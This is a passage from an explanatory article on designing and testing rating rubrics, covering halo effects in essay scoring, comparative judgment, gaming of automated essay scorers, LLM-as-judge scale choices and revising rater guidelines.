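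Raters had made an overall judgment first, which seemed the likely reason their scores on separate criteria agreed. To test this, the researchers had 27 raters score 632 stories, with each rater using only one criterion, so that nine different people scored each story. Scores on the different criteria still agreed. A rater with one criterion can still form a general impression of a story, so the experiment doesn't completely rule out a halo effect, but raters could not have been copying their own scores from one criterion to the next.

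The researchers then found overlaps in the rubric's wording. For example, a child had to write a story with a beginning and a complication to reach level 2 for form, and almost any such story also contains the "two or more connected ideas" required for level 2 for organisation. The researchers removed these overlaps and had 20 raters score 300 stories, but the pattern weakened only modestly.

That left the grid itself, in which the developers had given most criteria the same number of levels. Nothing in the theory of how children learn to write suggests that paragraphing and vocabulary develop in equal numbers of steps. Raters given more levels than they can distinguish have to invent differences or repeat the score they gave on another criterion, while too few levels prevent them from recording differences they see.

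A new team started from about 100 children's stories and counted the differences in quality they could see and describe. They found seven levels of vocabulary but only three of paragraphing, so they let the scales differ in length.

| | Original rubric | Redesigned rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 9 | 10 |
| Top score on each criterion | 7 on seven criteria, 6 and 5 on the others | between 2 and 6 |
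| Highest possible total | 60 | 42 |
| Students per year | about 87,000 | about 72,000 |
| Distribution of totals | three peaks, near 9, 18 and 27 | one peak |
| Years with this pattern | 5 | 3 |
| Internal reliability | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The three peaks disappeared as soon as the new rubric came in and did not return in the three years reported. Internal reliability, which rises when students who score high on one criterion also score high on the others, fell slightly. Humphry and Heldsinger argue that the earlier figure was inflated, because giving a student the same score on every criterion makes the criteria look more consistent. A developer who compared the two rubrics only on internal reliability would have kept the worse one.

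But the smooth distribution is weaker evidence than it looks, because some halo could remain without producing peaks. A rater who still judged everything by general impression would now give a middling story 1 out of 2 for paragraphing, 2 out of 4 for narrative structure and 3 out of 6 for vocabulary, so the totals would no longer pile up at multiples of nine. Humphry and Heldsinger also rely on feedback from raters and a close look at the scoring patterns, which suggested that raters were making finer distinctions. They give no figure for the new rubric comparable to the 55%.

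The evidence that the new rubric works is stronger than the evidence for exactly why it works. In a separate study, its scores correlated at 0.921 with a ranking that 20 judges produced without the rubric. Australia adopted the new rubric when it moved to a single national testing programme. Humphry and Heldsinger saw similar runs of identical scores in other Australian writing tests, but acknowledge they haven't shown how widely the finding applies.

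Rating forms for chatbots often have the same grid, with a five-point scale for accuracy, another for clarity and so on. Before interpreting the separate scores, a developer could check how often raters gave a response the same number on every scale.

### Comparative judgment

The 20 judges in that separate study used comparative judgment, which involves no criteria. A judge looks at two essays at a time and decides which is better. Each judge made about 100 such decisions. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who showed in 1927 how to turn many choices between pairs into positions on a scale.

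In the version that most schools use, each essay has an unknown quality, and the chance that a judge prefers essay A to essay B depends on the difference between them:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the qualities of essays A and B. If they are equal, each essay has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A is one unit better, its chance is 73%, and if it is two units better, 88%. A computer finds the set of qualities that best fits all the judges' choices. Each essay needs to be compared with only a few others, as long as the comparisons link all the essays together.

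Judges compare essays instead of scoring them mainly so that their strictness doesn't matter. A harsh reader and a lenient one may give the same essay a 2 and a 4, yet agree that it is better than another. Judges also don't need to decide what a phrase like "somewhat conveys meaning" means.

Comparative judgement's reliability figures are often high, in good part because each piece of work is judged many times. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) analysed 49 assessments and found that a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and 0.90 took 26 to 37. At 30 comparisons each, Diederich's 300 papers would need 4,500 decisions, since every decision covers two papers, and judges would read each paper 30 times. Averaging his untrained readers' grades would reach 0.90 with about 20 readings per paper. However,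 the two kinds of reliability aren't strictly comparable, and making one choice may be quicker than giving one grade.

Some of the early reliability figures were also too high. To save time, some programs adaptively pair essays that seem close in quality on the results so far. Bramley (2015), in *Investigating the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, simulated this and found that it could produce a respectable reliability figure even when the winners were picked at random. Essays that won early by luck were then paired with other early winners, so later comparisons had little chance of correcting the early results. Choosing pairs at random avoids the problem.

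Other critics object to the lack of criteria, because a student can't learn from the ranking why an essay came 40th. The method also hasn't removed Diederich's schools of thought, since a panel that mostly cares about mechanics will produce a reliable ranking by mechanics. And a ranking can't show whether the best essay is good enough unless the organisers include some essays of known standard. Comparisons of chatbot answers have the same limit, since the better of two medical answers may still be dangerous.

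### Automated essay scoring

Computers offered another way to avoid paying so many readers. In 1966 Ellis Page, a former English teacher, described a program called Project Essay Grade. It measured features of the text that tended to go with good marks, such as essay length and average word length, because it could not understand the essay itself. Page called these features "proxes" because they approximated the qualities that human readers valued.

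Most later systems followed the same steps. Developers collect essays that people have already scored, have a program measure a set of features in each, and use regression to find the weights that best predict the human scores. The program then applies those weights to new essays:

predicted score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each x is a feature and each b is its weight. Over the years, developers replaced crude counts with measures of grammar, vocabulary and structure. They judged the programs mostly by how closely their scores agreed with those of human readers, often using quadratic weighted kappa, and the programs did well by that standard.

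Essay-scoring programs showed their weakness when people tried to fool them. In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues at ETS invited writing experts to trick e-rater, ETS's own scoring program, and told them how it worked. The experts were more successful at getting marks that were too high than too low. One of them wrote a few paragraphs and repeated them 37 times.

In 2014 Les Perelman, a retired director of writing at MIT, and a group of students automated the cheating. They built the BABEL generator, which took up to three keywords and produced grammatical nonsense full of rare words. In a demonstration that Steve Kolowich watched for *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, BABEL used the single keyword "privacy" to produce an essay that a commercial scoring program marked at 5.4 out of 6.

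The scoring programs did agree closely with human readers, but only on the kind of essays the developers had used to measure agreement. Among students who are trying to write well, those who use rare words correctly tend to write better essays, so rare words predict good marks. BABEL produced text that contained rare words but made no sense as an essay. Human readers would have noticed this at once, but the developers could not have discovered the problem by measuring agreement on ordinary exam scripts.

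Testing bodies responded with safeguards, and ETS now has guidance on detecting atypical input and on combining human and automated scores. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* that generative AI is appealing partly because developers no longer need to spend as much effort designing features by hand. A current language model would probably recognise BABEL's output as nonsense. But developers can't read its weights as Page could read those of his own system, so it is harder to know in advance what kind of bad essay would fool it.

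### Model essays and student essays

Language models now both write and score essays, and when a model's essay scores well on a rubric, the same question arises about what earned the points. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, examined 30 argumentative essays in Korean. Schoolchildren wrote six of them. Four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, wrote the other 24 and were told to write at elementary, middle or high school level. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored every essay on 16 criteria worth 100 points.

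The models' essays averaged 71.79 points and the students' 53.44, a gap of 18.35. Nearly half of the gap came from two criteria: spelling and other conventions of written Korean, and a register suited to the genre. The models received full marks for conventions in all 72 ratings and for register in 70.

Students did better than the models on some of the remaining criteria. They averaged 4.44 points for creative content, while the best model averaged 2.78, and they also led on natural Korean phrasing. They tied with one of the models on creative expression. The rubric's weights therefore affected the size of the models' overall lead. Half of the points were for expression, compared with 10 out of 45 in the national framework the readers based their rubric on. The models still stayed ahead under the other weightings Park and Han tried.

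The students' higher creativity scores are not firm evidence that they wrote more creatively than the models. The readers had helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models, and they guessed who wrote each new essay while scoring it. They may have found an essay more creative because they thought a child had written it. The study also had only two student essays per school level, and its models date from 2024, so their awkward Korean phrasing may no longer be typical.

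The readers agreed much less about creative content and natural phrasing than about the total score. For the total score, the intraclass correlation was 0.61 for a single reader and 0.82 for the average of the three. The single-reader figures were only 0.19 for creative content and 0.09 for natural phrasing, both well below the median correlation of 0.31 between Diederich's readers, who had no rubric. These estimates are rough because they come from only 30 essays and coarse scales. Taken at face value, they imply that a reliability of 0.90 would require averaging the scores of about 40 such readers for creative content and about 90 for natural phrasing.

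## Choosing criteria, scales and weights

A developer who wants answers to be "appropriately cautious" can look for criteria by comparing answers, as Humphry and Heldsinger's team found levels of vocabulary by comparing children's stories. Any difference that matters to a careful reader could become a criterion. For example, of the four answers about the father who fell, two recommend getting help tonight, two include a question about blood thinners, and one recommends waiting until morning.

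The user asked only whether to wait, so a rubric based on the request alone would leave out blood thinners. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI systems that search the web and write long reports, includes such unstated requirements. For example, a good explanation of a medical treatment mentions side effects or costs even if the user didn't ask about them. Three commercial systems handled explicit requests fairly well, but 45–50% of their failures involved unstated requirements or combining information from several sources.

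*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) instructs expert rubric writers to make each rubric complete, meaning that any answer with full marks and no penalties must be good. A writer can check this by trying to invent a bad answer that would still get full marks. The fall rubric fails the check, because a 1,500-word answer that advised urgent assessment only in its last line would score 10 out of 10. The developer might add a criterion such as "Advises assessment within the first two sentences".

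### One test per criterion

*Rubricon* (2026), a method for writing and revising rubrics automatically, has four rules for criteria. Each criterion should have a clear condition for passing, need no outside reference, test only one requirement, and make sense without the other criteria.

The criterion "Advises urgent assessment and explains why" combines two requirements. Answer B, the single sentence about the emergency department, meets only the first, so a rater has to guess whether that is enough. Model graders also make mistakes on compound criteria. The developer can split this one at the "and", but splitting a criterion can sometimes lose part of its meaning. If "Names confusion after a fall as a warning sign" became "Mentions confusion" and "Mentions the fall", an answer could pass both without connecting them.

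The criterion "Recommends the right level of care" tests one thing, but the rater has to work out what the right level is. Someone without medical training can apply "Tells the user to have the father seen in person tonight" because it includes the clinician's decision.

Criteria that depend on each other cause less obvious problems. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents open-source software for grading with rubrics and tests it on university students' chemistry answers. One question had a criterion for fully explaining a relationship and another for partially explaining it. On "partially explains", a model grader disagreed with the human markers on 27 of 32 answers, mostly by giving credit where they had not. No student's total exceeded the points available from the other criteria, which suggests that the markers treated "fully" and "partially" as alternatives. The model judged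 each criterion separately, and a full explanation also meets the "partially explains" criterion if it is read literally. Rewording that criterion as "explains the relationship partially but not fully" would probably have prevented many of the disagreements.

Rubrics have no standard number of criteria. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) includes a prompt instructing a model to write five to seven, each under 45 words and testing a different quality. Sharma and colleagues' experts wrote 20 to 43 per request, which is more reasonable for a long research report than for advice about a fall.

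### Yes/no or a scale

In *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* (2025), Mallinar, Faranesh and colleagues at Google compared yes/no criteria with Likert scales for rating AI answers to questions about metabolic health. They started with broad criteria, many of them on Likert scales, and broke them into narrow yes/no questions, which they called a Precise Boolean rubric.

The new rubric was so long that having people complete it was too expensive. The researchers therefore made an Adaptive Precise Boolean rubric, which keeps only the questions relevant to a particular request and answer. Three medical experts decided by majority vote which questions were relevant. The researchers also had Gemini, Google's language model, judge relevance.

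Experts, non-experts and model graders then used the rubrics. Intraclass correlations were significantly higher with the yes/no questions than with the Likert scales. They were also higher with the adaptive version, which took both experts and non-experts about half as long as the Likert scales. Metwally and McDuff (2025), in a Google Research post with the same title as the paper, add that Gemini's decisions about relevance were only 77% accurate, yet agreement was as good as when experts made them.

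The researchers also tested whether the rubrics could detect worse answers. They took health data from 141 people with conditions such as diabetes or high cholesterol and had a model answer questions about each person twice. The second time, they removed key measurements and told the model not to use personal data. When a model graded both sets of answers, the second set scored clearly and consistently lower on the yes/no rubric, but the drop on the Likert scales was smaller and inconsistent.

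These are good reasons to prefer the yes/no rubric for this kind of work, but they don't establish that its scores are more valid. The test with missing data measured whether the rubric's scores fall when an answer stops using personal data. With a question such as "Does the answer refer to the user's cholesterol?", the score will fall when that figure is missing, even if the advice is just as sound. Better evidence would come from doctors' independent judgments of which answers were safer, or from what happened to patients who followed them.

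The study also doesn't show that the yes/no format alone raised agreement, because the questions became narrower and more numerous at the same time. A total based on many labels is usually more stable than one based on a few, and narrow questions on a three-level scale might have raised agreement just as much.

The automatic filter could also hide omissions, because Gemini was given the answer when it selected the relevant questions. If an answer about the father's fall never mentioned medication, the filter might drop the question about blood thinners. Raters would still agree with each other about the remaining questions, so their agreement would not reveal the omission.

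Sharma and colleagues compared yes/no labels with a three-level scale: satisfied, partially satisfied and not satisfied. They measured how well model graders matched human experts using macro F1, an accuracy measure calculated for each label and then averaged. The graders scored 0.72 to 0.76 with yes/no labels, but only 0.53 to 0.57 with three levels. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to distinguish good reports from bad ones.

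The gap probably exaggerates the benefit of yes/no questions. Random guessing among equally common labels would score about 0.50 with two labels and 0.33 with three. The researchers also produced the yes/no labels by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", which automatically removed every disagreement between those two labels. Their better argument for dropping partial credit is that the three systems ranked in the same order with or without it.

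Rao and Callison-Burch used both yes/no and graded criteria in a test of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. A model grader matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, a yes/no criterion, but only 38–58% of the time on four graded qualities such as helpfulness. On the graded qualities, it was within one level of the reference 85–93% of the time. Because only one criterion was yes/no, it is unclear from this test how much of the gap in exact matches is due to the format and how much to what each criterion measures. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend yes/no criteria where there is a defensible threshold, and ordered levels where differences between levels are meaningful.

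In the fall rubric, urgency may need levels because some answers, such as "Get him seen tonight if you can", recommend care that night but also allow waiting until morning.

### Describing the levels

If the developer chooses a scale for urgency, labelling the levels "poor", "fair" and "good" would leave the same argument to the raters. Rao and Callison-Burch take from educational testing the advice to describe things a rater can observe. "Cites at least three peer-reviewed sources" is such a description, while "demonstrates excellent research" is not. A scale for urgency could look like this:

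| Description | Share of the 5 points |
|---|---|
| Advises waiting, or does not say when to seek help | 0 |
| Recommends assessment tonight but accepts waiting as an alternative | 0.2 |
| Recommends assessment tonight and does not accept waiting | 1 |

The "if you can" answer clearly belongs in the middle row and gets one point. Raters no longer have to decide whether it "implies" that waiting is safe, so the developer could limit the 4-point penalty to answers that say so outright. The middle row is worth much less than half the points because an answer that accepts waiting is closer to bad advice than to good. Using the level numbers 0, 1 and 2 as points would have made it worth exactly half. Three levels are enough here, and the other criteria don't need to have three as well, as the equal-level grids in essay scoring showed.

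A scale's range can also affect the ratings. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The students' average was closest to the models' average on the 0–5 scale and furthest from it on the 0–10 scale. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so precision does not explain the difference. The 0–5 scale is a sensible default, although the best scale varied by task.

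*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026) tested such choices together in a larger comparison, combining ten models, four scales and three prompt lengths into 120 model graders. Each grader rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity, and the researchers compared these ratings with averages from 10 to 15 people per sentence. After conversion to a seven-point scale, a grader's average rating typically differed from the people's by only 0.11 points.

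A scale from −3 to 3 was the main exception. Models grading on it rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, and changing only the scale could move a model's average rating by up to 0.93 points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the models treated zero as "neutral", although on this scale it meant moderately toxic. Describing every value in the prompt reduced the error.

Scores on the finer scales, 0–1 with decimals and 0–100, were slightly closer to the human ratings on individual sentences. Some of that advantage arises because the average of 15 people's ratings is rarely a whole number, so a grader limited to whole numbers usually can't match it exactly.

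### Adding examples

The "if you can" answer would be a useful example in the guidelines because it lies near a boundary. An example can also go inside a criterion, as in "Names a warning sign (e.g. confusion)". When Sharma and colleagues added examples to their yes/no criteria, agreement between model graders and experts (macro F1) rose by 0.01 to 0.03. On the chemistry answers, showing a model grader five marked examples raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%. The grader corrected 54 labels but got 32 others wrong that it had previously got right. Both gains are small, though examples are easy to add.

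Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longest prompts combined worked examples, descriptions of the levels and general principles, so the study doesn't show which of these mattered. Together they brought toxicity ratings closer to human ratings, with Krippendorff's alpha rising from 0.910 to 0.941, but made almost no difference for sentiment.

More detail can also change the kind of mistake a grader makes. In another part of the study, graders were given the correct answers to 600 very hard exam questions and judged whether responses were right. Accepting wrong responses accounted for 81.3% of their errors with the shortest prompt but 52.4% with the longest, while overall accuracy hardly changed. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss this shift, which matters because some errors are worse than others. For example, crediting an answer for urgent advice it lacks is worse than failing to credit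 advice it gives.

The choice of model mattered more than the prompt or the amount of reasoning. Average accuracy was 96.5%, which is somewhat inflated because the researchers took a label as correct if at least 90% of the graders agreed on it. People decided only the remaining 47 of the 600 items. On those 47, two graders that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend starting with short prompts and cheap models, which makes sense for judging sentiment or checking an answer against a key. Judging whether a response is "appropriately cautious" seems closer to judging toxicity, where people agreed less and longer prompts helped.

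### Which criteria graders dispute

A yes/no criterion can still be hard to judge. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, apply 931 yes/no criteria to research reports from three AI systems. AI researchers had written the criteria for 65 specialised questions. The two graders disagreed on 21.5% of the labels. Rao and Callison-Burch then sorted the criteria by keywords:

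| Kind of criterion | Labels compared | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 30 | 36.7% |
| Critical analysis | 513 | 27.9% |
| Explanation | 2,061 | 21.1% |
| Comparison | 597 | 19.8% |
| Enumeration | 27 | 14.8% |
| Depth | 84 | 14.3% |

Graders plausibly disagree more about whether a report assesses a method's limitations well than about whether it lists three methods. But some rows rest on little evidence. Each criterion produced three labels, one per system, so the figure for depth comes from 28 criteria and the figure for quantitative criteria from 10. A criterion could also belong to several categories. Rao and Callison-Burch call the analysis descriptive and warn that it does not show that rewriting criteria would improve reliability.

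Differences in strictness explain part of the disagreement. In three quarters of the disputed cases, Gemini marked a criterion as met and Claude did not. Both graders are models, so human graders might disagree about different criteria. For the fall rubric, the table at most justifies piloting a criterion like "Weighs the risks of waiting" more carefully than one like "Asks about blood thinners".

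### Weights and penalties

Developers usually set weights by judging how important each criterion is. *Rubricon* labels criteria critical, major or minor and gives them 5, 3 or 1 points. Sharma and colleagues use weights from −5 to 5 and treat criteria weighted 4 or 5, positive or negative, as mandatory. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) defines weights that are never negative and add up to 1, so the total score needs no rescaling.

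Changing one weight can break a tie between answers. Answer B, which sends the father to hospital, ties with answer C, which gives no advice. If the developer used *Rubricon*'s points and called the question about blood thinners minor, its weight would fall from 2 to 1. B would then score 0.56 and C 0.44, which seems the right order.

However, weights alone can't make a criterion essential. If the developer later added three minor criteria that C met and B did not, C would again score higher than B. Sharma and colleagues point out that a score of 60% can mean either an answer with dangerous gaps or a sound one that lacks polish. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by reporting mandatory criteria separately, or by capping the score of any answer that fails one.

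Raters may also not use the weights as intended. The chemistry data included each student's total but not the points for each criterion, so Rao and Callison-Burch estimated the points by regression. The estimates reproduced the totals almost perfectly for three of the four questions. They matched the totals much less closely for the fourth, partly because the markers had given 13 students full marks without ticking any criteria. The markers had apparently recognised a correct answer and skipped the list.

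A penalty can take two forms. The fall rubric subtracts 4 points if an answer says or implies that waiting is safe. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* asks for criteria that are always good to satisfy, so the rubric would instead award 4 points for "The response does not say or imply that waiting is safe". The table compares the two forms and adds a fifth reply, "I can't give medical advice."

| | Subtract 4 | Subtract 4, no score below zero | Add 4 for avoiding the error |
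|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (meets everything) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Answer B (go tonight) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Answer C (informs, no advice) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Answer D (see a doctor in the morning) | −0.1 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |

Adding points for avoiding the error keeps the answers in the same order, but it gives the refusal more than a quarter of the marks for saying nothing. *Rubricon* removes criteria that evasive answers can satisfy, and might remove this one. Rao and Callison-Burch's software subtracts penalties but raises negative totals to zero by default, so the refusal and the dangerous answer both score zero. Allowing negative totals seems better for a rubric about caution.

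When a criterion subtracts points, "met" means that the answer did something wrong, and graders can easily get this backwards. They may also penalise an answer that only warns against an error, as in "Some people think it is safe to wait, but it isn't." Rao and Callison-Burch deal with both problems in their software by instructing the grader to mark an error as present only if the answer makes it, and not if the answer mentions it as a warning.

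### Clinicians and models as rubric writers

These decisions take time, especially for prompt-specific rubrics. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of writing such rubrics and tested whether a model could write them instead. They studied Hyperscribe, a tool that turns recordings of medical appointments into updates to patients' records. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics, two for each of 823 cases.

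A clinician compared three to five notes that versions of Hyperscribe had written for the same case, picked the best and the worst, and then wrote weighted criteria, typically about five. A model grader scored each of these two notes three times with the rubric. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. Clinicians found it hardest to write criteria for treatment plans, for who had said what, and for patients' emotions.

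OpenAI's o3 model also wrote one rubric for each case, without that test. The researchers used all three rubrics to rank ten notes per case from each of seven versions of Hyperscribe. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

| | Versions 1–4 | Versions 5–7 |
|---|---|---|
| Median score of the notes | 83–84% | 94–95% |
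| Median tau, two clinicians' rubrics | 0.47–0.57 | 0.38–0.43 |
| Median tau, a clinician's and the model's rubric | 0.34–0.44 | 0.42–0.46 |

In the later versions, the model's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. But that was partly because the clinicians' rubrics agreed less than before, since most notes were now good and differed less in quality. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this, but also think the model's rubrics improved, because their agreement with the clinicians' rubrics rose slightly. That explanation is doubtful because the model wrote only one rubric per case, so the rubrics stayed the same while the notes changed.

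Agreement was also modest throughout. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.42 means that two rubrics put a pair of notes in the same order about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Every rubric had to include criteria for completeness and for not repeating the existing record, which probably raised agreement. Shah and colleagues point out that similar rankings don't mean the model identified the same clinical problems as the clinicians.

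The difference in cost is much clearer. An accepted rubric written by a clinician took 17.7 minutes, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour, while a model-written one cost about $0.02. The clinicians' figure includes choosing the best and worst notes and testing the rubric, but the gap would still be very large without that work. Shah and colleagues recommend using model-written rubrics for routine checks and continuing to compare them with clinicians' rubrics. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the work and employs several of the authors.

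Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *OpenRubrics*, give the model more help by showing it a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. In one example, a user asks for the negative of "I was delighted to hear from you". The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". The model compares the two answers and writes "hard rules", which are explicit requirements such as making the sentence negative, and "principles", which are less obvious qualities such as negating the right part of the sentence.

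The model then judges the same pair again using the rubric, and the researchers discard any rubric that leads it to choose the rejected answer. They use the remaining rubrics to train two small models, one to write rubrics for new prompts and one to compare answers with them. Together the two models averaged 70.1 on a set of benchmarks for predicting preferences, compared with 57.7 for the same base model without the training. Since the training improved both the rubric writer and the grader, the gain doesn't measure rubric quality alone.

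Like Shah and colleagues' test for clinicians, the filter checks whether a rubric reproduces a choice that someone has already made. A rubric could pass for a bad reason, such as rewarding length when the preferred answer happens to be longer. Trying the rubric on a new pair of answers would be a harder test. The preferences may also be biased, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. For the science and medical prompts, they came from other AI models.

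The method also depends on which answers the model compares. Comparing answers A and B about the fall would probably produce a criterion about blood thinners, while comparing B and D would probably produce one about urgency. None of the four answers covers when to call an ambulance, so comparing them would not reveal that gap. *Rubricon* uses separate steps to check for missing requirements.

Using a model to polish finished criteria can make them worse. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand and rephrase their experts' criteria, agreement between model graders and experts, measured by macro F1, fell by about 0.2, many times more than examples had raised it. They suspect that the longer versions changed the meaning and emphasis of the originals.

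## Testing and revising the guidelines

Developers test guidelines by having raters use them, because reading them isn't enough to tell how well they work. Someone who only read the longer criteria in Sharma and colleagues' test, for example, might well have preferred them to the originals. Developers often revise guidelines several times before the real labelling starts.

### The revision cycle

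The first draft only has to be good enough to try out. Two or more raters use it to separately label a pilot sample, which is often small. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 items to expose ambiguities and missing rules. For *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), a dataset of outcomes from clinical trials, raters worked through batches of 10, 30 and 92 abstracts and refined the guidelines after each batch.

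Comparing outputs helps test criteria as well as choose them, so the sample needs outputs that differ. In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) imagine one spreadsheet that calculates its totals with formulas and another with the same numbers pasted in. A rubric that checks only the numbers gives both full marks, although the totals in the second won't update when someone edits the spreadsheet.

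The developer calculates agreement from the first labels, before the raters discuss them, because agreement after discussion mostly reflects the raters' ability to settle their differences. For *MDACE* (2023), a dataset of evidence for medical codes, two coders labelled the same three patient charts, reviewed their disagreements, and left those they couldn't resolve to a supervisor. Agreement was low before the review and high after it.

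Separate agreement figures for each criterion help the developer decide what to revise. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of conversations with AI companions, reports Krippendorff's alpha before discussion for 36 of its 49 categories of behaviour. The median was 0.76, but the figure for "compulsive return behavior" was only 0.53, which makes its definition an obvious candidate for revision. A pilot can't test a criterion that never comes up in its sample, and the other 13 categories have no estimate, probably because many were rare.

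The next step is to sort the disagreements by cause. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, do this for model graders by comparing the graders' labels with reference labels that people assigned earlier. For each pattern of errors, a reviewer reads five disputed items, or up to ten if the cause is unclear, and checks whether the written rule settles them.

| What the reviewer finds | Cause | What needs attention |
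|---|---|---|
| The rule clearly supports the reference label | Grader's mistake | The grader |
| The rule clearly supports the grader, or similar items have different reference labels | Doubtful reference label | The reference labels |
| The rule is vague, incomplete or contradictory, but the construct's definition settles the case | Faulty text | The wording |
| Settling the case would take a new decision about what to measure | Unfinished definition | The construct |

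Tai and Li reword a rule only if the same fault explains most of the cases they reviewed, so that one odd item doesn't lead to a new clause. For each change, they log the old and new wording, the reason and the expected effect. Human graders who make mistakes usually need more training, and a longer rule may not help.

The raters then label new items, because they may remember what the group decided on the old ones, and the new wording was written to fit those cases. Tai and Li planned their revisions on one set of documents and tested them on another, without using the second set's results to change the wording again. The errors they targeted became less frequent in both projects they studied.

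A harmful revision can go unnoticed if it isn't tested on fresh items. Hasanbeig and colleagues repaired rubrics using outputs from three models and checked the repairs on the same outputs. AI reviewers audited 19 of the repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful. Some of the harmful repairs made the rubric allow a mistake that all three models had made.

Guidelines also need testing with new raters, because a pilot team learns things from its discussions that it doesn't write down. Tai and Li describe guidelines for classifying politicians' statements after European summits, for example as claiming credit or shifting blame. The original team reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training. Independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. A developer who plans to send guidelines to hundreds of contractors should expect an alpha closer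 to 0.43.

*Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) suggests that two rounds of testing and revision are usually enough and recommends a kappa of at least 0.8. Once satisfied, the developer gives the guidelines a version number and the main labelling begins.

### Inferring a rater's working policy

Reading disputed items one by one takes too long when there are many raters, and asking raters to explain their labels is expensive and not very reliable. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to infer each rater's rules from their labels alone.

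They first make a list of concepts that might matter for safety, such as "weaponry" or "model: changing the subject", and have a language model mark which ones are present in each conversation. These marks describe the content without judging whether it is harmful. Then they fit a small model to each rater's safe or unsafe labels. One version is a list of rules, such as "unsafe if it contains A, or if it contains both B and C". The other gives each concept a weight:

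P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ))

Here c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and b sets the starting point. The weights w can't be negative, so a concept can only make the "unsafe" label more likely. Both versions treat a conversation as safe unless it contains evidence that it is unsafe.

Oesterling and colleagues applied the rule lists to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations between users and a chatbot. The users often tried to provoke the chatbot, but raters had to judge only its reply. The researchers fitted one list to each rater's labels and another to labels from safety experts, then looked for rules that appeared only in the rater's list.

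Some raters called a conversation unsafe when the user was offensive, even if the chatbot replied safely. The instructions already covered this, so the raters had misread them and needed clearer instructions or more training. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts counted deflection as safe, but the policy did not make clear whether it was good enough. More training would not fix that until someone decided what the policy should be. The policy was also unclear about follow-up questions, which can encourage a user to continue with a harmful topic.

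The method finds the unusual rule, but a person still has to compare it with the instructions to see whether the rater misread them or they left something out. Even then, the rater may have understood the instructions and disagreed with them.

The inferred rules are also only approximate. Oesterling and colleagues tested them on the labels that five language models gave to new items from two safety datasets. The rule lists correctly predicted 71–83% of the labels on the first dataset and 76–80% on the second. The paper's summary reports more than 80%, but the lists exceeded that for only some of the models on the first dataset and for none on the second. The lists identified only 47–78% of the items that a model had labelled unsafe, so they miss many of a rater's reasons for objecting.

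The method gave more encouraging results in a controlled test. The researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the inferred rules correctly showed the difference. They have not yet tested whether revising a policy with this method raises agreement. For now, the method seems most useful for choosing which conversations to read and which raters to talk to.

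### One criterion, two revisions

The fall rubric takes off 4 points if an answer "says or implies that waiting is safe". Suppose two raters apply this criterion to 50 answers and disagree about 14. In three of the 14, the answer mentioned waiting only to warn against it, and one rater penalised it by mistake, which calls for training. The other 11 allowed waiting on some condition, such as "if he seems comfortable", and the wording doesn't make clear whether that implies waiting is safe.

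The developer first deletes "or implies", so version 2 reads "States that waiting is safe". The raters apply it to 50 new answers. The developer then tries a third version on another 50: "Tells or allows the user to leave the father without medical care until morning, even on a condition. Does not include warnings against waiting."

The developer has also set aside 20 answers that a doctor, who had not seen the rubric, thought would probably lead a relative to wait. The raters label these under all three versions.

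| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters say "met" | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Both say "not met" | 26 | 45 | 29 |
| Only the first says "met" | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Only the second says "met" | 5 | 0 | 2 |
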